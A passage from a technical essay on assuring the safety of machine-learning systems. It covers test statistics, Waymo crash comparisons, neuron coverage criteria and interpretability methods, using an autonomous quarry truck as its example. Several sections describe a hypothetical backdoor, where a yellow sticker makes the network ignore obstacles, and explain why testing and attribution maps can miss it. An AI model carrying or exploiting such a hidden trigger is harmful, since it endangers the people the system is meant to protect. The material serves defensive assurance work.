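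The distribution column is the weak part. Werner and colleagues fill it in only for attributes with a single value, and leave the rest until someone has collected the data. If the distribution is then copied from the data set, developers who check the data against the ODD will find a perfect match, even though the data may not resemble real air traffic. To test whether it does, they need a distribution from an independent source, such as traffic records.

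### Requirements that resist numbers

Altitude is easy to put in a table because instruments measure it, but a requirement to "recognise a person" is harder to tabulate, as the oven's hand detector showed.

The requirement "detect 99.9% of people" depends on what counts as a person. Images from a quarry might show a worker crouching behind a wheel, a worker under a tarpaulin, or a poster of a worker in a helmet. In practice, the people who label the images will decide which of these count, using whatever instructions they have. Those instructions become part of the safety requirement, so safety engineers should review them as carefully as the percentage.

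One way to make the requirement more specific is to list kinds of people and set a limit for each. A separate limit for construction workers would have exposed SMIRK's problem with the man in its verification images. Another way is to avoid the concept of a person and require the truck to stop for anything in its path taller than 30 centimetres. This is easier to test, but it does not help a truck that needs to predict where a person will walk.

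Agogino and colleagues suggest a third approach, finding features inside the network that correspond to concepts in the requirement. Engineers could then restate the requirement in terms of the network's internal values and check it with verification software. This would give internal-structure testing a direct role, but someone would first have to show that the feature labelled "person" corresponds to people.

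### No worse than what it replaces

The truck calculation started from a target of one collision in a million hours, which someone had to choose. A common proposal is that the new system should be no worse than the person or system it replaces. The public already accepts that level of risk, and a stricter target could delay replacing a more dangerous system. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on AI, also uses a comparative target.

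BMW's criterion is a "positive risk balance", meaning that switching the system on should reduce risk on average. Werling and colleagues compare the system's injury rates with those of human drivers at three levels of severity, and add a safety factor so that the system must beat them by a margin. In their illustrative figures, people driving in traffic jams suffer 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or one severe or fatal injury in about 6.7 million hours. With a safety factor of two, the system's rate would have to stay below one in about 13 million hours.

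The baseline is difficult to choose. Human drivers include people who are drunk or exhausted, so a system could beat the average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. The baseline must also come from the same conditions the system will operate in. Werling and colleagues point out that narrowing the ODD can make the target stricter, because people may have fewer accidents in the easier conditions. A developer who compared a system for traffic jams with human driving on all roads could get a misleadingly favourable result. Data for the comparison may also be scarce. Ten deaths are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and a system that does something new may have no human equivalent.

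When counting crashes against an automated system, Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. This could exclude some collisions that a good human driver would have avoided.

The most serious objection to a comparative target is that average safety can improve while some people become less safe. A car that prevented many rear-end collisions but often failed to detect construction workers could still have a positive risk balance, even though the workers never agreed to bear the added risk. A fault in a network is also present in every vehicle that runs it, whereas a tired driver endangers only the people nearby. A comparative target is therefore more defensible as a minimum, with separate limits for groups and situations whose risks the average could hide.

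## What data and test results can show

The quarry truck's network must miss no more than one obstacle in every 1,000 encounters. Its developers have to show that it meets this limit, and almost all their evidence will come from images that people took, selected and labelled.

### How a data set can mislead

Under AMLAS, data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A data set can fall short on any of these criteria without lowering the test score.

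| Property | Meaning | A failure that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The data come from the equipment and conditions of the intended use | The images come from a smaller truck with a lower camera, so obstacles stand out against the sky |
| Complete | The data cover every condition and kind of object in the ODD | Nobody photographed a worker lying down |
| Balanced | The data include enough examples of each kind | Only 100 of 10,000 obstacles are people, so a network that misses half of them still finds 99.5% of obstacles |
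| Accurate | The labels and measurements are right | Labellers overlook half-hidden workers, and the network learns to overlook them too |

These failures stay hidden because the test images usually come from the same cameras, sites and labellers as the training images. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. Testing the network on more photographs of R66s would not have exposed the mistake. Explainability methods, which relate a network's outputs to features of its inputs, can identify associations like the one between this shape and helicopters.

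Agogino and colleagues give almost the same list of properties, but with "representative" instead of "balanced". These two properties can conflict. Developers might fill half the training set with dusty images so that the network learns to cope with dust, even if only one encounter in 100 is dusty. A test set with the same mix would give the wrong overall miss rate unless someone reweighted the results.

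### Keeping three sets apart

Under AMLAS, developers use a training set and a test set, while independent staff keep a separate verification set. The names vary between fields. Agogino and colleagues call the tuning data "validation data" and the final evaluation data "test data".

Splitting the images at random can easily spoil this arrangement. The truck takes ten images of each obstacle, so if a random 80% of the images go into the training set, almost every obstacle in the test set will also be in the training set. The network can then score well by recognising particular rocks. Developers can avoid this by keeping all images of the same obstacle in the same set. Holding back a whole site or season for testing is stricter still.

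A test set also becomes less informative as developers reuse it. Suppose they train 20 networks that each miss 1% of obstacles, and test them all on the same 1,000 obstacles. The networks will miss about ten on average, but by chance the best will typically miss only about five. If the developers choose that network, they will estimate its miss rate at about 0.5%, half the true rate.

The verification set is meant to catch this error, but it can have the same problem. If the network fails, the developers will want to study the images it missed and retrain it. A second run on the same images then partly measures how well they fixed those misses. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, describes a process that keeps the final test data out of the training cycle. It warns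 that evaluating several models on those data without careful control can invalidate any guarantee about performance on new inputs. The process also includes a later, independent check that developers used the data correctly throughout.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the verifiers test the network on *n* obstacles and it misses none. The true miss rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the encounters are independent and representative of the quarry, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

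(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To support a limit of one miss in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the verifiers therefore need about 3,000 encounters without a miss. The 95% means that a network with a higher miss rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time, not that this particular network has a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

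Each encounter counts as one trial, however many images the truck takes. If the network's misses are fully correlated within each encounter, counting the 3,000 images from 300 encounters as separate trials would make the bound on the miss rate ten times too low.

The rule can also fail a network that meets the limit. A network that misses one obstacle in 2,000 has half the permitted miss rate, but only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to miss no more than about one in 58,000. The verifiers could decide in advance to allow one miss, but they would then need about 4,700 encounters to support the same limit. If the developers retrain the network after a miss, the earlier successes belong to a different network, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

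### Failure rates too low to test

The truck meets an obstacle about once every ten hours. The table shows how long one truck, or one aircraft system, would have to run without a failure to support each of three claims.

| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed | Continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| At most one miss in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 encounters | 3.4 years |
| At most one miss in 100,000 encounters, the limit if dust also blinds the backup | 300,000 encounters | 340 years |
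| At most one failure in a billion hours, a traditional aviation target for catastrophic failures | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

A large fleet shortens these times, but 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would still need 340 years to support the last claim. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered running several versions of a program and choosing the output by vote. The calculated reliability of such a system depends on the versions failing independently, and demonstrating that independence would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

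Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. They showed that if a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone with no useful prior knowledge should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

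Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the truck's network is sound and misses one obstacle in 10,000, and a 10% chance that it is flawed and misses one in 500. After 1,000 encounters without a miss, the probability of a flaw falls to about 1.6%, so the assessor is more than 98% confident that the network meets its limit. The zero-failure rule requires three times as much testing. But the result depends heavily on the prior. If the assessor had started with a 50% chance of a flaw, the same test would leave a 13% chance.

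For conventional software, assessors can base a prior on the development process and the record of earlier versions. This is harder to justify for a network, because retraining can change its behaviour in unintended ways. Internal-structure testing might help, but only if someone has shown that networks that pass these tests fail less often in use. Without that evidence, an assessor cannot say how far a good result should move the probability. Even combined with testing, no realistic prior is likely to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, since the assessor would have to be almost certain before testing began that the network met that target.

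### What 271 million miles can support

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), published by the RAND Corporation. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure rule, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's fatality rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

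Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in that first estimate. It compares its crashes in five metropolitan areas, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road. The uncertainty in the last column below is calculated from Waymo's crash counts, with the human rate treated as exact.

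| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo's mileage is more than enough to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. It is enough for serious injuries only because the difference is so large. Waymo had three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The mileage is still too small to compare deaths alone, and Waymo gives this as its reason for not reporting them separately. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average that Kalra and Paddock used.

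The human rates are more uncertain than the intervals suggest. Drivers don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Removing that correction would lower the first reduction to roughly 75%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the comparison sets new cars full of sensors against an average fleet that includes old cars, so it mostly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, partly answers this objection. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

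ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. The institute found that, over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure varied from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. It also depends on the researchers' judgement of which minor collisions a reasonable person would have reported. They kept only 22% of the 736 crashes that companies operating automated vehicles had reported.

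These results are strong evidence that Waymo's service has reduced injuries on the streets where it runs, but weaker evidence about its current software. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because each version alone has too few. It also drove most of the miles while carrying passengers, after it had decided that the cars were safe enough. Waymo describes the mileage as retrospective validation and bases the decision to release each version on a safety case. A developer seeking approval for a first product has no such mileage.

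### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network can perform on new inputs than on its training data. If one were tight enough, developers could support a claim about new inputs without collecting a separate test set. A simple version is

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

where *n* is the number of independent training examples and *M* is the number of different networks that training could have produced. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. *M* matters for the same reason that choosing the luckiest of 20 candidates did. Training selects a network because it does well on the data, and with more networks to select from, more of that success may be luck.

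SMIRK's pedestrian detector has about 7.5 million parameters. If the computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, the number of possible networks, *M*, is 2 to the power of 240 million, and ln *M* is about 166 million. With a million independent training examples, the square root term in the bound is about 9, or 900%. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing that term to 1% would take more than 800 billion examples.

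A single test on fresh data gives a much tighter bound. The network is already fixed, so *M* is 1, and 15,000 independent examples are enough to reduce the term to 1% with 95% confidence.

More sophisticated bounds replace the count of possible networks with a measure of the trained network's complexity. They need this measure because standard image networks can memorise random labels, as Zhang and colleagues showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), and any bound that covers everything such a network could learn has to allow for that case. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used properties of the trained weights to obtain a bound of about 16% on the error rate of a small network that recognised handwritten digits, compared with a measured error of about 3%. Their bound does use the network's internal structure, but a safety engineer would still prefer the measured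 error.

EASA managed a research project on these problems, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which ran from 2022 to 2024. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis studied data representativeness, generalisation guarantees and the robustness of models and learning algorithms (EASA, 2024). The consortium assessed methods and tools on complex aviation examples and proposed a generic development pipeline. EASA used the early findings in its own guidance for developers. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* includes a grid to help developers choose methods of checking data completeness and representativeness, but the grid does not show how much data is enough for a given failure rate.

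### Where the assumptions fail

The zero-failure rule and the bounds assume that inputs in service come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Cima and colleagues say that this assumption must be checked before any guarantee can be made about unseen data.

A system can fail in conditions its safety data do not cover, as Waymo's driverless cars did on freeways. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles there. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three had driven into a closed section of Route 101. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over the same kind of failure, and the department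 noted that the latest incidents came after corrective action. Waymo said the recent Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed its injury figures even if those had covered freeways. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

Rare events are hard to test even when the test conditions are right. If 30 of the truck's 3,000 successful encounters took place in dust, the zero-failure rule supports a limit of one miss in 1,000 overall, but only about one in ten for dust. Some events will not appear in the test at all. Waymo's cars have driven into flooded streets and passed school buses that were letting children off. Testers can estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and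 credited to Alan Turing. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of encounters. If 60 kinds of obstacle turned up only once in the truck's 3,000 encounters, about 2% of future encounters will be with something new, or about one every 500 hours.

A simulator can produce synthetic data for a million dusty encounters overnight, but a perfect score on them bounds the miss rate only in the simulator. To apply the result to the quarry, the developers have to show that the network behaves the same way on real images. Suppose they recreate 300 real encounters in the simulator, and the network gives the same answer in both versions every time. By the zero-failure rule, the answers could still differ in up to 1% of encounters. The developers can therefore claim only that the miss rate is below about 1%, however many simulated encounters they add.

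The calculation does not hold when an adversary chooses the inputs, because a failure rate describes how often bad inputs turn up by chance. A saboteur at the quarry, or an enemy facing a military vehicle, will look for an input that causes a failure and use it every time. Suppose the truck's network has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and this one makes it ignore any obstacle with a yellow sticker. The network would get a perfect score in three thousand or even three billion encounters without a sticker. Evidence of safety against this threat has to cover the worst input an attacker could find within stated limits, such as the size of the sticker or the number of attempts.

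## Measuring how much of a network the tests exercise

A code coverage report would not warn testers who missed the truck's backdoor, because a single image runs every line of the program that computes the network's output. Sun, Huang and colleagues explain in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* that such a program's control flow is too simple to reflect what the network learned in training. The network's activations change from image to image, so researchers have devised more than a dozen ways to measure coverage from them.

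### Counting active units

Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced the simplest measure, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). It is the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates beyond a threshold *t*:

neuron coverage = |{*n* in *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

Here *N* is the set of units, *T* is the set of test inputs, and the bars mean "the number of". The activation of unit *n* for input *x* is out(*n*, *x*), which DeepXplore rescales so that each layer's activations run from 0 to 1. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give an example with six units, in which one input covers 67% of them at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. They print the formula with "for all" instead of "for some", which taken literally would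 mean that extra tests could never raise coverage. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, count a unit as covered as soon as any input activates it.

DeepXplore altered images and kept any that fooled at least one of several similarly trained networks. According to Harel-Canada and colleagues, the 2017 DeepXplore study found that neuron coverage was a better measure than code coverage, and that test inputs tended to be more varied as neuron coverage rose. *DeepGauge* (2018) restates the argument that tests with higher coverage reach more of a network's states and so are more likely to find defects.

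*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved almost 100% coverage. It reports that corner-case behaviour still appeared after coverage reached that level.

### A network that fails at full coverage

A network with three units is enough to show the problem. It takes two inputs, *x*1 and *x*2, each between 0 and 2, and computes:

- *h*1 = max(0, *x*1)
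- *h*2 = max(0, *x*2)
- *h*3 = max(0, *x*1 + *x*2 − 1)
- *y* = *h*1 + *h*2 − 1.5 × *h*3

The requirement is that the output *y* is at least 0 for every permitted input.

Suppose a tester tries the input (1, 1). All three units have an activation of 1, so neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 is already 100%. The output is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which passes. At (2, 2) the activations are 2, 2 and 3, and the output is 2 + 2 − 4.5 = −0.5, which fails. The same three units are active in both cases, so the second test does not increase coverage.

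The network fails, giving a negative output, whenever *x*1 + *x*2 exceeds 3, which is true for an eighth of the permitted range. Ten random inputs would find a failure about three times out of four, whereas a tester who stopped at full coverage would stop after one input.

Raising the threshold doesn't help much. If a unit counts only when its unscaled activation exceeds 1.5, the inputs (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 2) together still cover all three units, and both give an output of 0.1. Establishing whether *y* ever falls below 0 requires a proof for the whole input range, like the one in a later section.

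### Finer measures

Later measures record more than whether a unit is on. The table gives what the main ones count.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Each unit's range in training, cut into *k* equal sections; the share of sections that some test reaches |
| Neuron boundary coverage | The regions below and above each unit's training range; the share that some test reaches |
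| Strong neuron activation coverage | The share of units that some test pushes above their training maximum |
| Top-k neuron coverage | The share of units that are among the *k* most active in their layer for some test |
| Sign-sign coverage | Pairs of units in adjacent layers; the share for which two tests switch both units while the rest of the first unit's layer stays on or off as before |
| Surprise coverage | Bands of distance from the training activations; the share of bands that some test falls into |
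| Neural coverage (NLC) | How much the activations in each layer vary, separately and together |

DeepGauge introduced the first four. Suppose the training inputs for the three-unit network cover the whole permitted range, so that *h*1 and *h*2 run from 0 to 2 and *h*3 from 0 to 3. If each unit's range is split into two sections, the tests (0.5, 0.5), (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 2) reach all six sections, and the network passes all three tests. If each range is split into three, the top section of *h*3 runs from 2 to 3, and the network fails almost everywhere in it. A tester who reaches every section will then almost certainly find the fault.

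This works only because *h*3 happens to track the sum of the two inputs. K-multisection coverage treats each unit separately, so if no unit tracked the sum, tests with one input high and the other low could fill every section without making both high together.

Neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage increase when tests produce activations that never occurred in training. These metrics may help someone looking for strange behaviour, but a test set that represents the ODD well could score low on them.

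### Adapting MC/DC

Sun and colleagues, three of whom worked at the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, developed sign-sign coverage by adapting MC/DC, the aviation measure that requires tests to show each condition changing a decision by itself. They treat each unit in the network as a decision and the units that feed it as its conditions. Two tests cover a pair of units if, from one test to the other, the condition unit switches on or off, no other unit in its layer does, and the decision unit also switches. The ministry's AI policy also mentions structural coverage.

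The analogy with MC/DC is weaker than it looks, because a unit in a network can change its value while staying on. In ordinary code a condition is either true or false, so if the other conditions stay the same, only the condition being tested has changed. In a worked example from Sun and colleagues, the condition unit's activation falls from 0.4 to 0, and the decision unit's weighted input falls from 0.8 to −14. But a neighbouring unit, which counts as on in both tests, also rises from 0 to 2. The published weights show that the decision unit would not have switched without the neighbour's change, yet the pair counts as covered.

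Sun and colleagues define further criteria that take account of values. Value-sign coverage concerns cases where the decision unit switches because one or more units in the layer below change value by an amount the developer considers significant, although none of them switches. The failure in the three-unit network is such a case if the output counts as a decision. Between (1, 1) and (2, 2), every unit stays on while the output goes from 0.5 to −0.5.

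A tester aiming for value-sign coverage would therefore find this fault, but partly by luck, because the requirement's limit is zero, where the sign changes. If the requirement were that *y* is at least −0.25, the tests (1, 1) and (1.6, 1.6) could give the same coverage and both pass, while (2, 2) would still fail.

Some pairs of units are also impossible to cover. Neither *h*1 nor *h*2 ever switches off for a permitted input, so no tests can satisfy sign-sign coverage for a pair that includes either one. This is obvious with three units, but in a large network a tester would struggle to tell an impossible pair from an untested one. Measuring sign-sign coverage can also take too much computation, because any two tests might together cover a pair of units, and 5,000 tests make about 12.5 million pairs of tests. Ren and colleagues left it out of their experiments on language models for this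 second reason.

### Measuring surprise and spread

Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed surprise adequacy in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2019). It measures how far the activations for a new input are from those the network produced on its training data. If all the training inputs to the three-unit network were close to (1, 1), the usual activations would be close to (1, 1, 1). The activations for (2, 2) are (2, 2, 3), which is about 2.4 away in a straight line, so this input would rank as surprising. If the training inputs were spread over the whole range, the same input would not rank as surprising, even though the output would be equally wrong.

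Surprise has no natural maximum, so to turn it into a coverage measure, the developer chooses an upper limit, divides the range up to that limit into bands, and counts the bands that the tests reach.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) introduced neural coverage (NLC), which uses no thresholds or bands. For each layer, NLC adds up the variances of the units' activations and the absolute covariances between them. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests give a unit activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests that give 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

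The 2021 paper proposes ignoring any test that would reduce the total, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that a single layer contributed more than 89% of the total. Two of the five researchers, Kim and Yoo, helped to invent a rival measure, surprise coverage, but anyone can check the variance example by hand.

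### Whether coverage tracks defects

Early support for these measures came from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In DeepGauge's experiments, adding such examples to a test set generally increased its coverage. Li, Ma and colleagues objected in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that high-coverage tests had probably found faults because of the search for adversarial inputs rather than the coverage itself.

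Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether test suites with higher neuron coverage fool a network more often. They took two standard methods of generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewarded activity spread across more neurons. By varying this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites, with more than 200,000 images, for eight networks that recognised digits, recognised objects or steered a car. Of 64 correlations between coverage and how often a suite fooled the network, only two were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Suites with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images, with a negative correlation between coverage and naturalness in 44 of 64 results.

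The method itself may cause some of the harm, since adding a second objective to an attack often makes it worse at the first. The experiment is still good evidence against generating tests to increase neuron coverage, which is the use Harel-Canada and colleagues warn about.

Other studies took different approaches and mostly agreed. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, examined whether coverage-guided tests are useful for retraining. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), coverage rose but the networks' quality did not improve accordingly. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven measures, including two based on surprise, and concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of fault detection.

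*NPC* (2022) has a more favourable result. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage increased as a test set contained more natural errors, meaning ordinary inputs that the network got wrong, but not always as it contained more adversarial ones. The conclusion about coverage therefore depends on which errors count as defects, and natural errors matter more for a quarry truck than for a weapon that an enemy is trying to fool. Kim and colleagues suggest testing coverage measures against networks with planted mistakes, such as wrong training settings, because developers regard these as faults too.

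### Language models, and a control for novelty

Adding new inputs to a test set can raise its coverage whether or not they reveal errors. Ren and colleagues controlled for this in a study of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They started with 5,000 examples that each model had classified correctly and made two sets of altered copies. Small changes to letters or words left the model's answer the same in one set and made it wrong in the other. They then measured how much coverage each set added to the originals. The table gives the averages for the models that generate text one word at a time.

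| Measure | Added by harmless changes | Added by changes that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| k-multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 points | 22.6 points |

Across all models and measures, inputs that caused errors added only about 0.3% more coverage than harmless ones. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage is related to errors, but far too weakly for testers to detect errors with it. A tester who saw neuron boundary coverage rise by 22 points could not tell whether the new tests had exposed thousands of errors or none.

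The largest model had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Ren and colleagues also averaged each unit's activation over all the words in the input. Averaging makes the calculation manageable, but it could hide a unit that responds strongly to one word. A backdoor trigger in text might work this way.

### Simpler ways to choose tests

Testers often have more images than they can label, so they want to label the ones most likely to reveal errors. They can rank the images by coverage or by the network's uncertainty, which can be calculated from its outputs alone. DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2020, measures this uncertainty by squaring the probability that the network gives to each possible answer, adding the squares, and subtracting the total from 1. An image scores 0.5 if the network gives two answers 50% each, and about 0.02 if it gives them 99%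 and 1%. Testers label the images with the highest scores first.

Feng and colleagues found that DeepGini outperformed both neuron coverage and surprise coverage. Weiss and Tonella confirmed this in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning* (2022), and found that even simpler measures, such as the probability of the network's preferred answer, did equally well. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) also reports that coverage is neither an effective nor an efficient way to prioritise tests, although the paper promotes a competing method that uses the network's internal activity.

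These results set a demanding baseline for any test that uses a network's internal structure, since a tool that uses every activation should find more errors than one that uses only the final answer. However, an uncertainty score will not flag an image that the network gets wrong with complete confidence, which might happen with the sticker.

### What coverage is still good for

Defenders of coverage make the more modest claim that it can help testers find and fill gaps, even if it cannot certify that they have done enough. An experiment by Ren and colleagues provides some support. They compared sets of 2,500 and 5,000 examples from a single class with a set of 5,000 drawn equally from two classes. They expected the two-class set to have the highest coverage, and the sets' coverage followed the expected order in 30 of 33 cases. If two test sets for the quarry truck were the same size and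 only one included people, that one would probably have higher coverage.

Their evidence on variety within a class is weaker. They assumed that a set of ordinary examples is more diverse than noisy copies of a few, and coverage was higher for the ordinary examples in 26 of 33 cases. Kim and colleagues dispute this assumption. They found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images from a standard set of small photographs produced almost the same spread of activations as the full test set, so images that look repetitive to a person may still produce varied activations in the network.

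Coverage can also guide the search for new tests. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered versions from 1,000 examples. In the guided searches, they kept altering any version that increased coverage.

| What guided the search | Inputs out of 10,000 that caused errors |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
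| All three together | 2,045 |

The gain of 15 from neuron coverage is small enough to be due to chance. Using the three measures together found 29% more errors than random changes did, a useful improvement. The guided search took about 265 seconds, but Ren and colleagues give no time for the random search, which might have found as many errors if it had run longer.

Several researchers recommend combining coverage with other evidence. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, argue that structural measures and measures based on differences from the training data complement each other. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, say that testing gives more assurance when it combines structural measures with measures that do not depend on the network's structure. They also note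 that structural measures can be resource-intensive in practice because developers retrain networks so often. A coverage result applies only to one set of weights, so each new version needs a new measurement.

A percentage alone does not show where the gaps are. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting coverage for each layer separately, much as software tools report it for each file. The quarry truck's testers could also list the units that some training images activate strongly but no test image does, then look at those training images for gaps in the test set that a pass rate would not reveal. If most of them show the quarry at dusk, the test set probably needs more images taken at dusk.

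The same list might expose the network's response to the yellow sticker if one unit responded only to stickers. But the network could also produce that response through units that ordinary images activate, just as the three-unit network fails at (2, 2) with the same units active as at (1, 1). The list would then contain no gap for the testers to investigate.

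## Inspecting what a network has learned

Coverage measures can show that no test activated a particular unit in the quarry truck's network, but they don't show what that unit responds to. Interpretability methods are meant to show this by relating the numbers inside a network to things a person can name, such as a worker or a yellow sticker. Evidence that a network contains information about stickers is easy to mistake for evidence that stickers affect its decisions, so a safety case needs to distinguish the two.

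### Four methods on a very small network

Suppose the part of the truck's network that controls braking has only two units. Unit *h*1 is 1 when an obstacle is in view, and unit *h*2 is 1 when a yellow sticker is in view. Each is 0 otherwise. The truck brakes if the output *y* is above 0.5. Two suppliers deliver networks that differ only in how they calculate *y* from these units.

- Network A: *y* = *h*1
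- Network B: *y* = *h*1 − *h*2

Network B has the backdoor. For an obstacle with a sticker, A outputs 1 and the truck brakes, while B outputs 0 and the truck drives on. Without a sticker, the two networks always give the same output.

An attribution map, or saliency map, shows how much each part of an input contributed to one output. A common version multiplies each input value by the rate at which the output changes with that value. Engineers usually apply it to pixels, but the arithmetic is the same for the two units. When the obstacle has a sticker, the sticker's contribution is 0 in network A and 1 × (−1) = −1 in network B, which exposes the backdoor. When there is no sticker, the contribution in B is 0 × (−1) = 0, so the two maps are identical. This kind of map can therefore reveal the trigger's effect only if the engineer has an image that contains the trigger.

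Integrated gradients, a refinement of this method, measure contributions relative to a reference input, so the choice of reference can change the explanation. With an empty scene as the reference, the sticker unit contributes 0 to network B's output for an ordinary obstacle. If the reference scene contains a sticker, the same unit contributes +1, because the sticker's absence helps explain why the truck brakes.

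A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. Engineers collect images with and without stickers, record the activations for each, fit a simple formula that separates the two groups, and test it on new images. In this example the formula only needs *h*2, so the probe classifies every image correctly on both networks. This shows that information about the sticker is present, but it can't show that the network uses it, because the probe works equally well on network A, whose output doesn't depend on *h*2.

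Real networks rarely have a unit as tidy as *h*2. One unit often responds to several unrelated things, and many researchers think that networks represent more concepts than they have units, by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a particular combination of activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how a feature dictionary tries to recover these directions. A sparse autoencoder, the usual tool, is a second network that learns to approximate each set of activations as a sum of a few dictionary entries:

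*x* ≈ *z*1*d*1 + *z*2*d*2 + … + *zm**dm*

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and most of the *z* values are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and discourages using many entries at once. Afterwards, a person or a language model labels each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it.

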